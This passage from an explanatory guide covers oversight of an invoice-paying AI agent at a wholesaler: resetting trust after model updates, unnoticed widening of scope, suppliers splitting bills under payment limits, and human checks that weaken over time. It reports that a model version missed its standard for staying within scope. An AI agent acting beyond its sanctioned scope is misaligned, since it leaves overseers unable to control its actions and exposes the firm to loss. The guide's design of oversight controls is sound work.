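The bank's limits still apply to a new version of the agent, because they are set outside the model. But the new version may not behave in the ways that justified the agent's level of autonomy. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra stayed within scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, then found that GPT-6.1 Astra missed its standard. A wholesaler whose vendor replaced one of these models with the next could not assume that the agent would follow its instructions as closely as before.

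Starting again on the first rung after every update would be safe but impractical. With monthly updates, no version would make more than about 840 payments, so the agent would never reach the 1,000 that the first gate requires. The firm could instead reset as much as the change calls for:

- After a small repair, such as a fix for one supplier's layout, run the old invoices through the new version and carry on if the results are no worse.
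- After a change of language model, also give it invoices that it ought to hold, restart the count towards the next gate, and have clerks check every payment for two weeks.
- After the agent gains a new tool or permission, review it alongside the existing ones and start the new skill in draft only.

The firm could also ask the vendor to keep the same version for three months, long enough for about 2,500 payments. Urgent security repairs should not wait that long, so the clerks would have to accept a few days of extra checking when those are made.

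### Scope that widens without a decision

An agent's scope often widens without anyone deciding to widen it. Syed and colleagues sort uses of agents into four risk tiers, from drafts that a person reviews up to work in healthcare and critical infrastructure. They warn that organisations use safeguards meant for the lowest tier in higher ones, often because they deploy agents faster than they assess the risks. Syed and colleagues place managing financial accounts in the second-highest tier, so an agent that began by summarising invoices for a clerk has moved up two tiers once it can pay them, even if its software has hardly changed.

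A task's stakes can rise when people or other agents rely on its results. In the agencies' procurement case, other agents gradually came to trust the procurement agent's output. At the wholesaler, warehouse staff might notice that the agent has paid a new supplier's first two bills and take this as proof that someone has vetted the company. The agent would still be paying £200 bills, but a mistake could now lead to a large order from a fraudulent supplier.

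Suppliers may also adapt to the limit. A supplier who learns that bills under £500 are paid within a day might split an £1,800 order into four bills of £450. The agent would then be paying for £1,800 orders even though no one at the wholesaler had raised its limit. A report that groups payments by purchase order would show this.

Human checks can also weaken while the written rules stay the same. Experienced users of coding agents tend to approve more actions automatically, and a clerk with a growing pile of invoices may postpone the same-day check until Friday. The agent can then make up to 200 payments before anyone looks at one.

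Commercial pressure can be built into a pilot's targets. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest "time-to-full-autonomy" as the main measure, checked against how often results get worse and how often the firm has to roll back. The checks help, but a manager whose bonus depends on reaching full autonomy quickly still has reason to hurry through the gates and avoid rolling back. The wholesaler would do better to measure the money saved minus the cost of errors and checking time, because an agent could then score well even if it stayed on the second rung permanently.

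The firm can make unplanned growth in the agent's role easier to notice by giving each permission an end date. Every quarter, the finance director would compare what she had approved with what the agent did, how many payments it made, who relied on them and how promptly clerks checked them. If she renewed nothing, the bank would return the limit to £500, and clerks would have to handle larger bills from the next morning.
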